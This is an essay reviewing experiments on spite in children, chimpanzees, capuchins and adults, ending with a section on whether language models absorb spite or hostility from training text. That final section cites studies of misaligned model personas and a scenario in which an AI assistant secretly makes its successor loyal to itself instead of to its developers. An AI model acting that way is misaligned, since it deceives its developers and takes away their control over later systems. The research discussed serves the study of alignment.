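- 1 and 1, or 1 and 2
- 1 and 1, or 2 and 0

Fehr and colleagues classed children as spiteful if they left the other child with as little as possible in all three choices. But a child who cares only about her own sweets will also take two sweets and leave the other child none, and has no reason to prefer either option in the other two choices. If she picks at random in those, she will be classed as spiteful a quarter of the time. The last column below shows how many "spiteful" children we should expect if everyone who refused to share had picked at random in the other two choices. The figures are for children whose partner came from their own playgroup, kindergarten or school.

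| Age | Children | Chose 1 and 1 over 2 and 0 | Classed as spiteful | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 23 | 9% | 22% | 23% |
| 5–6 | 36 | 22% | 22% | 19% |
| 7–8 | 56 | 45% | 14% | 14% |

The classification is therefore no evidence of spite in the two younger groups. The seven- and eight-year-olds were not choosing at random, because 60% preferred equality in both free choices. About 22% gave the other child nothing when giving a sweet was free. Nearly all of these also refused to let the other child have two, whereas children choosing at random would have refused only half the time. So about 11 of the 56 seem to have wanted the other child to have less, or to be ahead themselves.

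Mark Sheskin, Paul Bloom and Karen Wynn tested whether children would accept fewer tokens to get ahead of another child. According to Yale Daily News, each child divided tokens with another child who would arrive later in the day. The younger children preferred 7 tokens for themselves and none for the other child to 8 each. This preference requires a w below −1/8. Among five- and six-year-olds, 37% chose the fair option over the one that put them furthest ahead, compared with 71.6% of nine- and ten-year-olds.

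Envy cannot explain a preference for 7 and 0 over an equal split, and neither can revenge, since the other child had done nothing to provoke it. Peter Blake, a psychologist at Boston University, told the newspaper that only a wish for relative advantage could explain the results, but a child who wanted the other to have less would make the same choice. *Common and distinct equity preferences in children and adults* also found that children sought an advantage over others, whereas adults avoided one.

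### Refusing a bad deal

Blake and McAuliffe (2011), in *I had so much it didn't seem fair*, used a device that requires no arithmetic. Two children sit facing each other, and an experimenter puts sweets on a tray for each of them. One child has two handles, a green one that tips the trays outward so both children get their sweets, and a red one that tips them into a bowl in the middle so neither does.

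Suppose the trays hold 1 sweet for the child with the handles and 4 for her partner. She can pull the red handle, giving up her 1 sweet to take away her partner's 4, which makes sense if her w is below −0.25. It also makes sense if she is envious, since it removes a gap of 3. Or she may just be frustrated at getting a poor portion when a better one is in sight.

McAuliffe, Blake and Warneken (2014), in *Children reject inequity out of spite*, tested the last explanation with adults and with children aged 4 to 9. In one condition, refusing left both players with nothing. In the other, the partner had already received the better portion, so a player who refused lost a sweet without harming the partner. Frustration should lead to refusals in both conditions. Children refused more often when refusing deprived the partner, but adults did not.

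The comparison works like the one between the ultimatum and impunity games and has the same weakness. Refusing closes the gap between child and partner in one condition and widens it from 3 to 4 in the other, so an envious child would behave as McAuliffe and colleagues found. They call the motive spite, but the partner was always ahead, so the experiment does not show how these children would treat a partner who had the same amount as they did.

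The adult result is also doubtful. Steve Chang, a psychologist at Yale, suggested to the Yale Daily News that adults cared less about the Skittles used as rewards. An adult who doesn't want a sweet gives up little by refusing it, but probably doesn't mind if someone else gets four.

Frustration plays some part in these refusals. In *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children*, children of every age refused some poor portions even when they had no partner, but they refused more when a partner was present. Whether the experimenter had delivered the unequal portions on purpose made no difference, so the children were not bargaining with the experimenter for something better.

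The youngest children's refusals are harder to read as the enforcement of a moral rule. In two studies from Michigan State University, four-year-olds did not clearly treat unfairness as a moral violation unless the researchers pointed out the harm (DeJong, 2026, *Unfairness isn't morally wrong to preschoolers (or adults) in most cases*). Children also seem to care less than adults about what a proposer meant. In a simplified ultimatum game, children's rejections of the standard offer did not depend significantly, at any age tested, on what else the proposer could have offered (Bueno-Guerra and colleagues, 2016).

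Unequal situations can bother children well before they are old enough for these games. In *There is no joy like malicious joy*, Shamay-Tsoory, Kirshenbaum and Bauminger-Zviely (2014) report that 24-month-old children showed signs of pleasure at another's misfortune after an unequal situation ended. But a toddler may be pleased that her own disadvantage is over, regardless of what happened to the other child.

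### Seven societies

Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, ran the tray-and-handle experiment with 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. One child in each pair made 16 decisions. Eight were about equal portions of 1 each. The other eight were either all disadvantageous, with 1 for the child and 4 for the partner, or all advantageous, with 4 for the child and 1 for the partner.

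In all seven countries, children refused the disadvantageous portions more often than the equal ones. They did so by age 4 to 6 in the United States and Canada, but not until about 10 in Mexico. The tendency grew stronger with age everywhere except Mexico.

Blake and colleagues found that children refused advantageous portions in the United States, Canada and Uganda, but not in India, Mexico, Peru or Senegal. These refusals began several years later than refusals of disadvantageous portions. Spite cannot explain why children refused the larger share, because giving up 4 to take away 1 would require a w below −4. American children of about eight who were asked why they had turned down the better deal said that it wasn't fair, according to Boston University.

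Children may refuse a portion smaller than their partner's because they apply a norm of equal shares, but only when they are the ones losing out. Or they may be protecting their status against a rival, in which case the refusals should start earlier where children compete more. The Mexican children came from a Maya village of about 500 people, and many of the pairs knew each other, so Blake and colleagues suggest that they may have felt less competition or more goodwill. This is only a guess without a measure of how competitive childhood is in each place.

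The absence of refusals in four countries is weak evidence that children there don't mind having more. Only 437 children were offered advantageous portions, about 62 per country, across a wide range of ages. A modest effect among the oldest children would be easy to miss, and an effect might also emerge in adolescence or adulthood.

The age at which a behavior appears also depends on the task. In *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion*, Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues (2023) tested 120 Finnish children aged 4 to 8. Children as young as five preferred to throw something away rather than keep it and have more than someone else.

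### Chimpanzees

The Max Planck Society's *In spite of ourselves* (2006) describes an experiment in Leipzig in which a chimpanzee could pull a rope to send food either to another chimpanzee or to an empty room. It got no food either way. A chimpanzee that even slightly preferred the other to get nothing should have chosen the empty room, but the animals were neither generous nor spiteful.

In *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful*, Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007) gave chimpanzees a rope that collapsed a table and put the food on it out of everyone's reach. When another chimpanzee had stolen the food by sliding the table away, the victim collapsed the table 50% of the time, according to Live Science's *The Bright Side of Spite Revealed*. Chimpanzees almost never did so while they were eating from it.

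Chimpanzees also collapsed the table fairly often when another chimpanzee was eating food it had not stolen, about 30% of the time according to Kenneally's *Simian crime and punishment*. But the rate was also about 30% when the food was out of reach and nobody was eating it, so another animal's good luck did not raise the rate as theft did. Without that comparison, a rate of 30% would have looked like a great deal of spite. The chimpanzee had no access to the food, so collapsing the table took only the effort of pulling, and a spiteful animal would have had little reason to hold back.

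Other evidence suggests that chimpanzees react to personal injury. The review *Human and nonhuman norms* says that captive chimpanzees will make a sacrifice to watch a human who has treated them badly being punished. But researchers have not been able to get chimpanzees to punish a thief who stole from someone else.

In *Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game* (2007), Jensen, Call and Tomasello adapted the four games that Falk and colleagues had played with people. Eleven chimpanzees took part. The proposer chose between two trays of raisins and pulled one halfway. The responder could accept by pulling it the rest of the way, or refuse by leaving it alone for a minute. The table shows how often chimpanzees refused 2 raisins when the proposer would get 8, alongside the human figures.

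| Proposer's other option | Chimpanzees | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| 5 each | 5% | 44% |
| 2 for the proposer, 8 for the responder | 7% | 27% |
| None (8–2 again) | 11% | 18% |
| 10 for the proposer, 0 for the responder | 14% | 9% |

The chimpanzees' rates rose where the human rates fell, but the differences between the chimpanzees' rates were too small to be reliable. The chimpanzees also seemed calm, with tantrums or threat displays in fewer than 2% of trials, compared with 40% when the same animals had lost food in the earlier study. Jensen and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees do not share the human sensitivity to fairness.

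There are several reasons for caution about the chimpanzee results. A chimpanzee had to sit still for a minute with raisins almost within reach to refuse an offer, while a person only has to say no. When the researchers tested the same animals with nothing to gain from pulling, the animals held back only about 64% of the time. This matters most for offers of zero, which any animal with a negative w should refuse. Responders refused 44% of these offers, and some of their acceptances may have been habit. Their refusal rate was still higher than the 29% that Henrich and Henrich found among villagers in Yasawa, a result that does not prove humans lack a sense of fairness.

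The animals also all came from one colony and knew each other. Jensen and colleagues argue that this should have made sensitivity to fairness easier to find, because anonymity makes people less likely to offer fair shares or to accept unfair ones. The argument works for proposers but not for responders, because if anonymity makes people less willing to accept unfair offers, familiarity should have made refusals rarer. A responder might also hesitate to deprive a stronger neighbor.

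Brosnan (2023), in *A comparative perspective on the human sense of justice*, disputes the broader claim that only humans care about inequality, because individuals of some other species react badly when a partner gets something better. In many such experiments, though, the animal refuses its own food and the partner keeps the better portion. As in the impunity game, the refusal may be a protest, but it doesn't hurt the partner.

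### Capuchins

Kristin Leimgruber, Alexandra Rosati and Laurie Santos gave brown capuchin monkeys a similar rope and table, baited with breakfast cereal. In two of the conditions described in Yale Alumni Magazine's *Spite and malice and monkeys*, both monkeys could reach the tray at first. Then either the partner stole it or a human moved it to the partner. The monkey left without food could pull the rope and spill the cereal.

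Capuchins collapsed the table equally often in the two cases, according to Yale Daily News. Unlike chimpanzees, they punished a partner who had only been lucky. According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Capuchin monkeys punish those who have more* (2016), a comparison without a partner ruled out frustration as the cause, and the monkeys punished only when doing so directly left a newly favored partner worse off. Leimgruber described the attitude as "if I can't have it, no one can" in Hathaway (2016), *Monkeys express spite toward those who have more*.

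The monkeys' rope-pulling is better evidence of a wish to deprive someone than the chimpanzee studies provide, but envy could explain it as well as spite, and the researchers accept that a dislike of inequality could too. The monkey had already lost its food, so pulling the rope took only effort and removed the partner's advantage. A stricter test would give both monkeys the same amount of cereal and let one give up some of its own to spill the other's.

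The monkeys may also have been passing on their bad treatment. An earlier paper, *Give What You Get* (Leimgruber, Ward and colleagues, 2014), found that both capuchins and four-year-old children who had received a bad outcome tended to give one to a third individual. Other studies of how capuchins respond to inequality have had mixed results. Schweinfurth and Call (2021) found that the monkeys were more likely to object to unequal treatment in tasks that took effort, especially pulling tasks, and when researchers had not restricted their food.

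### From age and species to origins

A behavior seen in four-year-olds may still be learned, because children that age have had years of practice in dividing things with other children, usually with an adult watching. In the Swiss study, children without siblings were 28% more likely to share than children with siblings, which suggests that life at home already mattered. The gap of several years between Boston and the Maya village also suggests that experience matters, though it doesn't show which experience.

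A late start also doesn't show that culture is responsible, since some inherited traits, such as those of puberty, take years to appear. Blake told Yale Daily News that he was wary of attributing the change with age to maturation, because the age at which children began reacting to inequality had varied between studies.

*In the Light of Evolution* (2014) distinguishes homology, in which two species inherit a behavior from a common ancestor, from convergence, in which each evolves it separately. Suppose that humans and capuchins are spiteful and chimpanzees are not. Chimpanzees are much more closely related to humans than capuchins are, so either a common ancestor of all three evolved spite and chimpanzees later lost it, or humans and capuchins each evolved it separately. Both explanations require two changes, so the family tree alone doesn't favor either. It may also be that chimpanzees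 are sometimes spiteful and the experiments failed to bring it out.

Watson and colleagues call spite rare in animals but surprisingly common in humans. Part of this contrast may come from holding animals to biologists' stricter definition of spite.

Small samples make it even harder to show that a species lacks spite. If about 4% of chimpanzees were spiteful, the same rate as among the Slovak students who decided alone, a sample of 11 would include no spiteful animals about 64% of the time.

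## How far the results depend on stakes, procedure and the experimenter

About 4% of the Slovak students who decided alone paid to harm a peaceful stranger. In the experiments that Karakostas and colleagues pooled, people harmed others in about 30% of opportunities and destroyed about 20% of the money they could have. Much of the gap arises because different games allow different motives. Some of it may come from the size of the stakes, the way researchers ask the question, or what participants think the experimenter wants.

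### An average of unlike games

The pooled average covers seven kinds of game:

| Game | Opportunities in which people destroyed | Share of the destroyable money destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Vendettas | 60% | 51% |
| Contests | 48% | 15% |
| First-strike and mobbing games | 39% | 39% |
| Joy of destruction | 34% | 29% |
| Allocation choices | 25% | 21% |
| Money burning | 23% | 16% |
| Social dilemmas with counter-punishment | 14% | 6% |

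In a mobbing game, a player loses everything if all the other players name her as the victim. The 48% for contests is not a rate of spite because, unlike the 15% beside it, it includes sabotage that helps a selfish player win.

The average of 30% also depends on which games researchers ran. Vendettas supplied only 16 of the 346 observations, and the average would be higher if researchers had studied them more often. The confidence interval of 27% to 32% describes only the average. The underlying rates have an estimated standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, so a new experiment could easily find a rate anywhere from 0 to 70%. Even among published joy-of-destruction experiments, the plausible range is from 0 to more than 60%.

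### Comparing procedures across studies

Karakostas and colleagues used regressions to estimate the effect of each feature of an experiment, holding the others constant. The table gives the estimated change in percentage points, first for all games and then for joy-of-destruction and money-burning games alone. An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.

| Feature | How often, all games | How much, all games | How often, destruction games | How much, destruction games |
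|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy method | +6 | +9* | +2 | +11* |
| Money given, not earned | +11* | −1 | +6 | −2 |
| Online, not in a laboratory | +8 | +13* | +17* | +13* |
| In the field, not in a laboratory | +15* | +15* | +20* | +9* |
| Published | −3 | −8* | −6* | −11* |

These figures are less certain than the asterisks indicate. Each treatment counts as a separate observation, although several often come from the same laboratory and use nearly the same instructions. Researchers also did not choose their procedures at random, so the apparent effect of a feature may be due to something else about the studies that used it.

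The strategy method seems to affect how much people destroy more than how often they destroy. The lowest estimates of spite come from Bauer and colleagues and Staněk and colleagues, who both used this method, asking students to decide in advance how they would treat a hostile partner and a peaceful one. If the method makes people more destructive, even fewer would harm a peaceful partner in a real encounter. But asking both questions together may prompt people to answer them differently, which would exaggerate revenge and hide some spite.

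People destroyed money more often when the experimenter had given them their endowments, perhaps because they took the game less seriously. But the effect was not significant in destruction games alone, and Celse's random comparison found no significant difference in the share of burners.

Field experiments found more destruction than laboratory experiments with students. Karakostas and colleagues take this as support for the laboratory results. It suggests that students are not unusually destructive, and the adults in Bauer and colleagues' largest sample were more destructive than the students. But the farmers, herders or refugees in these field experiments played the same kinds of game, so the results are weak evidence about whether people pay to harm strangers when no researcher has offered them the chance. Researchers may also choose field sites because they expect scarcity or conflict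 to matter there.

Journals do not seem to favor experiments with a lot of destruction. In published joy-of-destruction experiments, people destroyed an average of 24% of the available money, compared with 40% in unpublished ones. This difference weakened when Karakostas and colleagues reclassified papers that appeared after their search ended in 2020. A more serious limitation is that they could include only experiments that somebody had written up. Researchers who found almost no destruction may have abandoned the project before writing a paper, and including such results would lower the average.

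### Larger stakes and imaginary money

In most of these games, harming another player costs little. The Slovak students gave up 50 cents to do it, and the Namibian herders gave up about a fortieth of a day's wage. If w is constant, the size of the stake should make no difference. Rejecting an offer of 2 out of 10 requires a w below −0.25, and so does rejecting 2,000 out of 10,000.

Early ultimatum games seemed to show that stakes have little effect on rejections. Hoffman, McCabe and Smith found no significant difference in rejections between stakes of $10 and $100. But proposers seldom make very low offers, so few responders in such experiments get the chance to reject one. Suppose 4 of 40 responders receive a low offer that half of all people would normally reject. All four would accept about 6% of the time by chance, so even no rejections would be weak evidence that higher stakes reduce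 them.

Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes matter in ultimatum games*, ran an experiment in India that produced many low offers and used much larger stakes than earlier experiments. Responders were less likely to reject a given percentage when the sum was larger, and rejections almost disappeared as the stakes rose.

A constant w cannot explain this, because the cost of rejecting rose in proportion to the damage. The result looks more like the effect of a fixed satisfaction from refusing, such as *a* in Jeon and Mago's formula. If refusing an insulting offer is worth $5 to a responder, she will turn down $2 out of $10 but accept $20 out of $100. There could be a similar limit on how much people will give up out of anger or pride. A destruction game with equally large stakes would show whether there is also a limit on what they will give up to do unprovoked harm.

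People might behave differently if no money were at stake. Masclet and Rebière (2023), in *Comparing Real and Hypothetical Incentives in Giving and Money Burning Experiments*, had people give and burn both real and imaginary money. The participants were adult professionals in continuing education, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Do Real Stakes Always Matter?* The amounts given and burned differed between real and imaginary money, but in both cases people responded in the same direction to changes in the price of giving or burning and in the starting distribution. Jeon and Mago report that real money slightly reduced destruction.

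The conclusion that antisocial preferences are not an artifact of hypothetical stakes matters little for the standard destruction games, because they pay real money. It is more useful for judging questionnaires. It suggests that hypothetical choices can show what makes people more or less destructive, but are a poor guide to how many people would do harm.

Spite can also go undetected when the money is imaginary. In Hamburg, 150 students made the same three kinds of choice that the Swiss children had made with sweets, but for real or imaginary payoffs of up to €1. Of the 80 students choosing with real money, 9 left the other person with as little as possible in all three choices, compared with 1 of the 70 choosing with imaginary money. However, real money also made students more willing to keep the whole euro, so greed may explain the increase, as it could explain the apparent spite of the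 younger Swiss children.

*Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* reports a study of 299 people in which many of those given the standard instructions for hypothetical payment still expected to be paid. Comparisons between real and hypothetical money may therefore understate how much real money changes behaviour.

### When harm is the only thing to do

When participants can only destroy someone's money or do nothing, they may destroy it to please the experimenter or just to have something to do. The dictator game has the reverse problem, because dictators can only give money or keep it, which can make them look more generous. When John List and Nicholas Bardsley separately let dictators take money as well, fewer of them gave any. Limited options can make people look nastier in the same way.

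In *On the relation between boredom and social behavior*, Müller-Boysen, Pirla and Pfattheicher measured how much people will pay for something to do. They analyzed data from 3,568 people in Britain, who watched a five-minute video of either a motionless stone or two magicians. Two minutes in, participants could click on up to five pictures, and each click cost them 10 of their 50 pence. Clicking on some pictures took 10 pence from another participant. Other pictures showed animals, and clicking on them affected no one else.

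Participants who could choose between these two kinds of picture made about 0.4 harmful clicks on average and 0.7 clicks on animals, so they spent nearly twice as much on a pointless activity as on harm. In another group, participants could also pay to increase someone's earnings, and they averaged only 0.2 harmful clicks and 0.8 helpful ones. Each group had more than 1,000 people, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop in harm.

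Each harmful click cost as much as it destroyed, so a constant w would have to be below −1 to justify it. Some people who made harmful clicks may have been curious or careless, like those who paid to click on animals. Since every participant could choose the animals, the experiment can't show how many people would have done harm if that had been the only option.

Boredom had little effect on harm. People who watched the stone were far more bored than those who watched the magicians, but they made almost the same number of harmful clicks (on average 0.39 and 0.36 when helping was not an option). Boredom increased harm in the earlier experiments by Pfattheicher and colleagues, but there harm was free and participants had nothing else to do. Both were also true of Abbink and Sadrieh's original game. Boredom is a less convincing explanation when people have to pay to harm others.

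In *How to prevent destruction*, Müller, Schwieren and Spitzer (2022) report that players in the ordinary version of a four-player game destroyed a substantial amount. Giving them another task to do at the same time, and describing what they could destroy as joint property, reduced destruction almost to zero. Jeon and Mago attribute the fall to almost zero to the wording, and report that the other task also reduced destruction significantly.

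According to Jeon and Mago, each of the other three players lost as much as the destroyer paid. A player would therefore destroy out of spite only if their w were below −1/3, and a change of wording should not stop such a player. The players may have destroyed less because the new wording reminded them that they were making the whole group poorer. The other task may have relieved their boredom or kept them too busy to think about destroying anything.

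In another money-burning experiment, people burned more when they were ahead than when they were behind, and they were especially likely to burn money when the distribution was equal. These effects reversed when the experimenters described equivalent choices as creating money instead of destroying it. Neither envy nor a constant w can explain the reversal, because both depend only on how much each person ends up with.

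Karakostas and colleagues accept that a wish to do something may explain some of the destruction in the simplest games, but argue that it cannot explain differences between treatments because it should be equally strong in all of them. That assumption is doubtful, because a curious person may be more willing to press the button when nobody can find out who pressed it. Karakostas and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sadrieh and Schröder that tried to control for this wish and still found antisocial behavior.

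### What participants think the experimenter wants

The experimenter's presence could also discourage harm, because participants may want to make a good impression. Vorlaufer (2019), in *Effects of double-anonymity on pro- and anti-social behavior*, tested this with 480 people in rural Namibia. Jeon and Mago give the destruction rates:

| Who could link a decision to the person who made it | Destroyed money |
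|---|---|
| Nobody, including the experimenter | 19.4% |
| The experimenter, but not other participants | 29.8% |
| The experimenter, whom participants told in person | 15.8% |

Vorlaufer found that complete anonymity had no significant effect on destruction and did not produce the most of it, although it should have if participants had been holding back to impress the experimenter. Having to tell the experimenter in person significantly reduced destruction in only one of the two comparisons. These results are weak evidence that people hide their spite from experimenters, and they give no sign that people destroy money to please them.

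When an authority openly pressed people to destroy money in destruction games, however, they did so 23 percentage points more often. In their discussion, Karakostas and colleagues list such pressure among the things that reduce destruction, but their regressions show that it increases destruction. The estimate comes from a single study, by Karakostas and Zizzo. It suggests that people will do harm if the experimenter makes it clear enough that they should, but most destruction games contain no such instruction.

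Participants may also guess that they are supposed to behave well. In destruction games, people who saw only one version of the experiment destroyed money about 12 percentage points more often than people who saw several. Karakostas and colleagues suggest that people who see several versions work out what the study is about and follow the norm against destruction. A demand effect can therefore make people look either more or less spiteful than they are.

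### Confusion

Mistakes matter most when few people want to do harm. If 5% of participants choose the opposite of what they intend, 5% will destroy money even when nobody wants to. When half of them want to, the errors cancel out and the rate remains 50%. An error rate of only 4% could account for all the harm that Slovak students who decided alone did to peaceful strangers.

Errors of this size are plausible, because many players who harmed others in Watson and colleagues' online game later misdescribed their own choice. But confusion cannot explain rates of money burning as high as those in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment.

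Asking for several decisions helps to separate mistakes from spite. The five Czech students whom Staněk and colleagues classed as spiteful chose to burn money in four different situations. If a peaceful student had an independent 5% chance of error in each situation, the chance of burning by mistake in all four would be about six in a million. A student who misunderstood the whole game, or chose the same answer every time without reading, could still be classed as spiteful.

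Random mistakes distort comparisons between groups much less than they distort the rates themselves. If 4% of one group and 13% of another want to destroy money, a 5% error rate raises the observed rates to about 9% and 17%. Both are too high, but the gap shrinks only from 9 points to 8.

### Which findings survive

Comparisons between randomly assigned conditions within an experiment are more reliable than estimates of how many people are spiteful. One of the most secure findings is that people treat partners more harshly when those partners were responsible for a bad outcome, because this appeared both when people decided in advance and when they reacted to an actual betrayal. The effect of fear in first-strike games is also too large to come from careless answers.

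The pooled studies add some support for the idea that unfair procedures increase destruction. People destroyed money about 9 percentage points less often when everyone had a fair chance to earn it, both across all games and in destruction games alone. In destruction games, they also destroyed money about 6 percentage points less often when they had to pay to do so.

Two other well-known results look weaker. Hiding destruction from the victim made a large difference in Abbink and Sadrieh's experiment, but no significant difference in the pooled destruction games or in the later test by Staněk and colleagues. Abbink and Sadrieh's students also became more destructive in the last round, but Karakostas and colleagues found no such effect in the 16 papers that had results for each round.

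The pooled studies also provide no clear evidence that being poorer than others makes people more destructive. This does not refute the experiments on envy, because games with equal endowments differ from those with unequal endowments in many other ways. Zizzo and Oswald's finding that players singled out the rich is better evidence, since it comes from comparing victims within the same groups.

The low rate of harm toward peaceful strangers is harder to estimate precisely. Mistakes, small stakes and the lack of anything else to do could all have raised the 2 to 4% rate found among students. The estimate could also be too low, because shame could hide some spite and adults in general may be more destructive than students. But Bauer and colleagues found a low rate among adults too when helping was also an option.

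## What the findings imply about the text that language models learn from

Language models learn to write by repeatedly predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in enormous amounts of human-written text from web pages, books and other sources. A training procedure adjusts the model so that the words people actually wrote become a little more likely. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which can continue almost any text, including recipes and threats. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes how OpenAI used rankings of a model's responses to reward those that suited the assistant character, and how that model became the first version of ChatGPT.

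If people often write about harming each other, a model that imitates their writing may pick up the habit. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) lists imitation as one of four ways an AI system could become spiteful. The other three do not depend on human text, so a model trained only on kind text could still become spiteful. A readiness to do harm can make a system's threats credible, training that rewards beating rivals can reward hurting them, and training can have unintended effects in new situations.

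Macé and colleagues also define spite more broadly than most economists do. They call a system spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. This definition includes revenge and hostility toward a particular group.

Their example of imitation is a system that copies a person who often retaliates even when there is nothing to gain. The worry extends to ordinary training text only if people act spitefully, their acts and motives appear in writing, that writing reaches the training data, the model learns to reproduce the spite, and assistant training does not remove it.

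### From acts to writing

People pay to harm others in experiments, but usually because they have a grievance or expect an attack. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), for example, describes an experiment designed so that participants would see the money they could burn as undeserved. Only 2 to 4% of students harmed a peaceful stranger in the strictest tests. Macé and colleagues also call a general preference for harming others rare and a wish to punish wrongdoers ubiquitous. So if language models learn from human conduct, they have many more examples of revenge than of unprovoked spite to learn from.

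A destruction rate of 10% is a share of opportunities to do harm, and most text does not describe such an opportunity, so the rate does not imply that 10% of text is spiteful. Writers also choose which events to record. Suppose that people have 1,000 chances to harm someone at some loss to themselves, and take 100 of them. If writers describe half of the harmful acts but only 1% of the occasions when people held back, they produce 50 passages about harm and 9 about restraint. Harm then appears in 85% of those 59 passages. If they are scattered among a million passages about other things, it appears in 0.005% of all the passages.

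Both percentages matter, because a model learns what tends to follow a particular context. The 0.005% will hardly affect how it continues a recipe, but the 85% could affect how it continues a story about someone who has a chance to take revenge.

### Why text may exaggerate or hide spite

Spite is probably more common in text than in behavior. People can post anonymously, which removes the fear of reprisal, although the experiments disagree about whether hiding destruction makes people more destructive. Conflict attracts readers, so a feud between neighbors is more likely to become a news story than 20 years of getting along. Revenge also makes a good plot. One web page in a collection studied in *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) advised readers to send a man a photo of a fake positive pregnancy test, copy in his girlfriend, and then "sit back, relax". But stories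 of feuds and revenge usually begin with an injury, so they exaggerate vengefulness more than malice toward people who have done nothing.

However, written accounts may leave out spite or disguise it. Someone who secretly damages a colleague's work has no reason to write about it, and the victim may blame bad luck. Even an honest account can disguise the motive, since few people describe themselves as spiteful and many can think of a reason why the other person deserved it. Much writing about cruelty also condemns it, so a model trained on such writing encounters spiteful acts together with disapproval of them.

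The people who write this text also come disproportionately from a few societies. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that C4, a filtered collection of English web pages, leans heavily toward Wikipedia, patents and American news. Its multilingual version has 2.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English and only 600,000 of Javanese. English text might therefore contain less antisocial punishment, which was heavy in Athens and Muscat but slight in Boston. This argument is weak, because such gaps did not always appear in one-round games, and a country's students may behave quite differently from the people who write most of its web pages.

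### Hostility in training collections

No one seems to have counted acts of spite in a collection of training text, but researchers have measured related material. Mendu and colleagues used a language model to classify 3 million English web pages from Common Crawl, a largely unfiltered copy of the web, and from C4 and FineWeb, which are cleaned collections. The classifier separated pages that promote hatred or violence from pages that report on it, study it or argue against it.

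| Source | Promotes hatred or violence | Discusses it neutrally or critically |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| C4 | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| FineWeb | 0.3% | 3.5% |

Discussion was 6 to 12 times as common as promotion, which supports the idea that much writing about harm does not endorse it. Cleaning did not reduce the share of hateful pages and may have increased it slightly by removing shopping sites and other pages with little prose.

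On 491 pages labeled by experts, the classifier found 61% of those promoting hatred or violence, and 27% of the pages it flagged were flagged wrongly. If it misses the same proportion on the open web, the true share in C4 and FineWeb could be up to about 0.5%. The share could also be far below 0.3%. Such pages made up 9% of the test set but are much rarer on the web, where a few false alarms per thousand pages would outnumber the real cases.

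These figures could overstate or understate the amount of spite in the text. A terrorist manifesto counts as promoting violence even if its writer has a political goal and doesn't want harm for its own sake. A polite account of a man who grew a hedge to block his neighbor's view would probably count as safe.

Even a small share can be a lot of text, since 0.3% of a collection of 7 trillion tokens would be about 20 billion. A small share may also be enough to influence a model, since researchers have changed models' choices with documents that made up about 1% of the training text.

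### What models learn from it

Base models reproduce hostility, but how much depends heavily on the text they are given. Mendu and colleagues gave six base models the openings of passages from web pages and had them continue. The results promoted hatred or violence about 1% of the time when the opening was harmless, 7% for all non-toxic openings, including those that discussed a harmful subject, and 65% when the opening was toxic. The last figure is inflated because the classifier judged the opening and continuation together, so a mild continuation could still count as toxic. The researchers had also chosen and cut the passages to make a harmful continuation as likely as possible. After the advice about the fake pregnancy test, one model continued with a warning to be careful.

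*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that the training text causes such behavior. The researchers trained small models on C4 with varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. A separate program rated the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100. On one set of prompts, the average rating rose from 41 with no 4chan text to 50 with 10%. However, the program rated offensive language, which people can use without being willing to pay to make a stranger lose money.

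Training a model on records of human choices tests more directly whether it can learn how people behave in experiments. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on more than 10 million choices by 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. When tested on participants who were not in the training data, the resulting model, Centaur, gave the option a person chose a typical probability of 64%. The original Llama gave it 56%, about the same as models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments.

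Llama had thus already learned something about human choices from ordinary text, but these averages cover memory tests and gambling tasks, where nobody can hurt anyone. The predictions also drew on each participant's earlier choices, which make the next one easier to guess. In additional tests that included economic games, Centaur predicted people's behavior well, while models without the extra training did not do so consistently. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that judging such a model requires examining its training data carefully. Centaur's success shows that a model can learn human choices from records of them, but not that it would absorb the same tendencies from novels and web forums.

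Rare behavior is especially easy to miss. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, partly on records of economic games played by people in more than 50 countries. General-purpose models were better at predicting the average person than at reproducing the variety among people, while models trained on behavioral data preserved more of that variety. If 3 people in 100 would harm a peaceful stranger and a model predicts that nobody will, its predicted rate is off by only 3 percentage points, but it misses all of the spiteful behavior.

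Predicting spite is also different from being spiteful. A good novelist can predict it, and an assistant needs to do so to warn a user about a vindictive colleague. The worry is that the assistant character itself becomes spiteful. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* suggests how this could happen. It describes personas as bundles of traits that tend to occur together in the training text. A model learns these personas, and the assistant is roughly a new combination of them, so strengthening one trait might also strengthen others.

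*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) offers some support for such bundles. Researchers trained models on answers to questionnaires about narcissism, Machiavellianism or psychopathy. The models then scored higher on a questionnaire that shared no questions with those used in training, and they scored highest on Machiavellianism whichever trait they were trained on. But the researchers trained the models in dark traits deliberately, and the models gave up nothing by agreeing with callous statements.

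### Text about how AI systems behave

The best evidence that pretraining text can shape an assistant's choices comes from a study of text about AI rather than text about people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied only the training text about AI systems. They asked each version what an AI assistant would do in thousands of scenarios, each with one acceptable and one harmful option. In one scenario, the assistant could secretly make its successor loyal to itself instead of to its developers.

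| Training text | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% |

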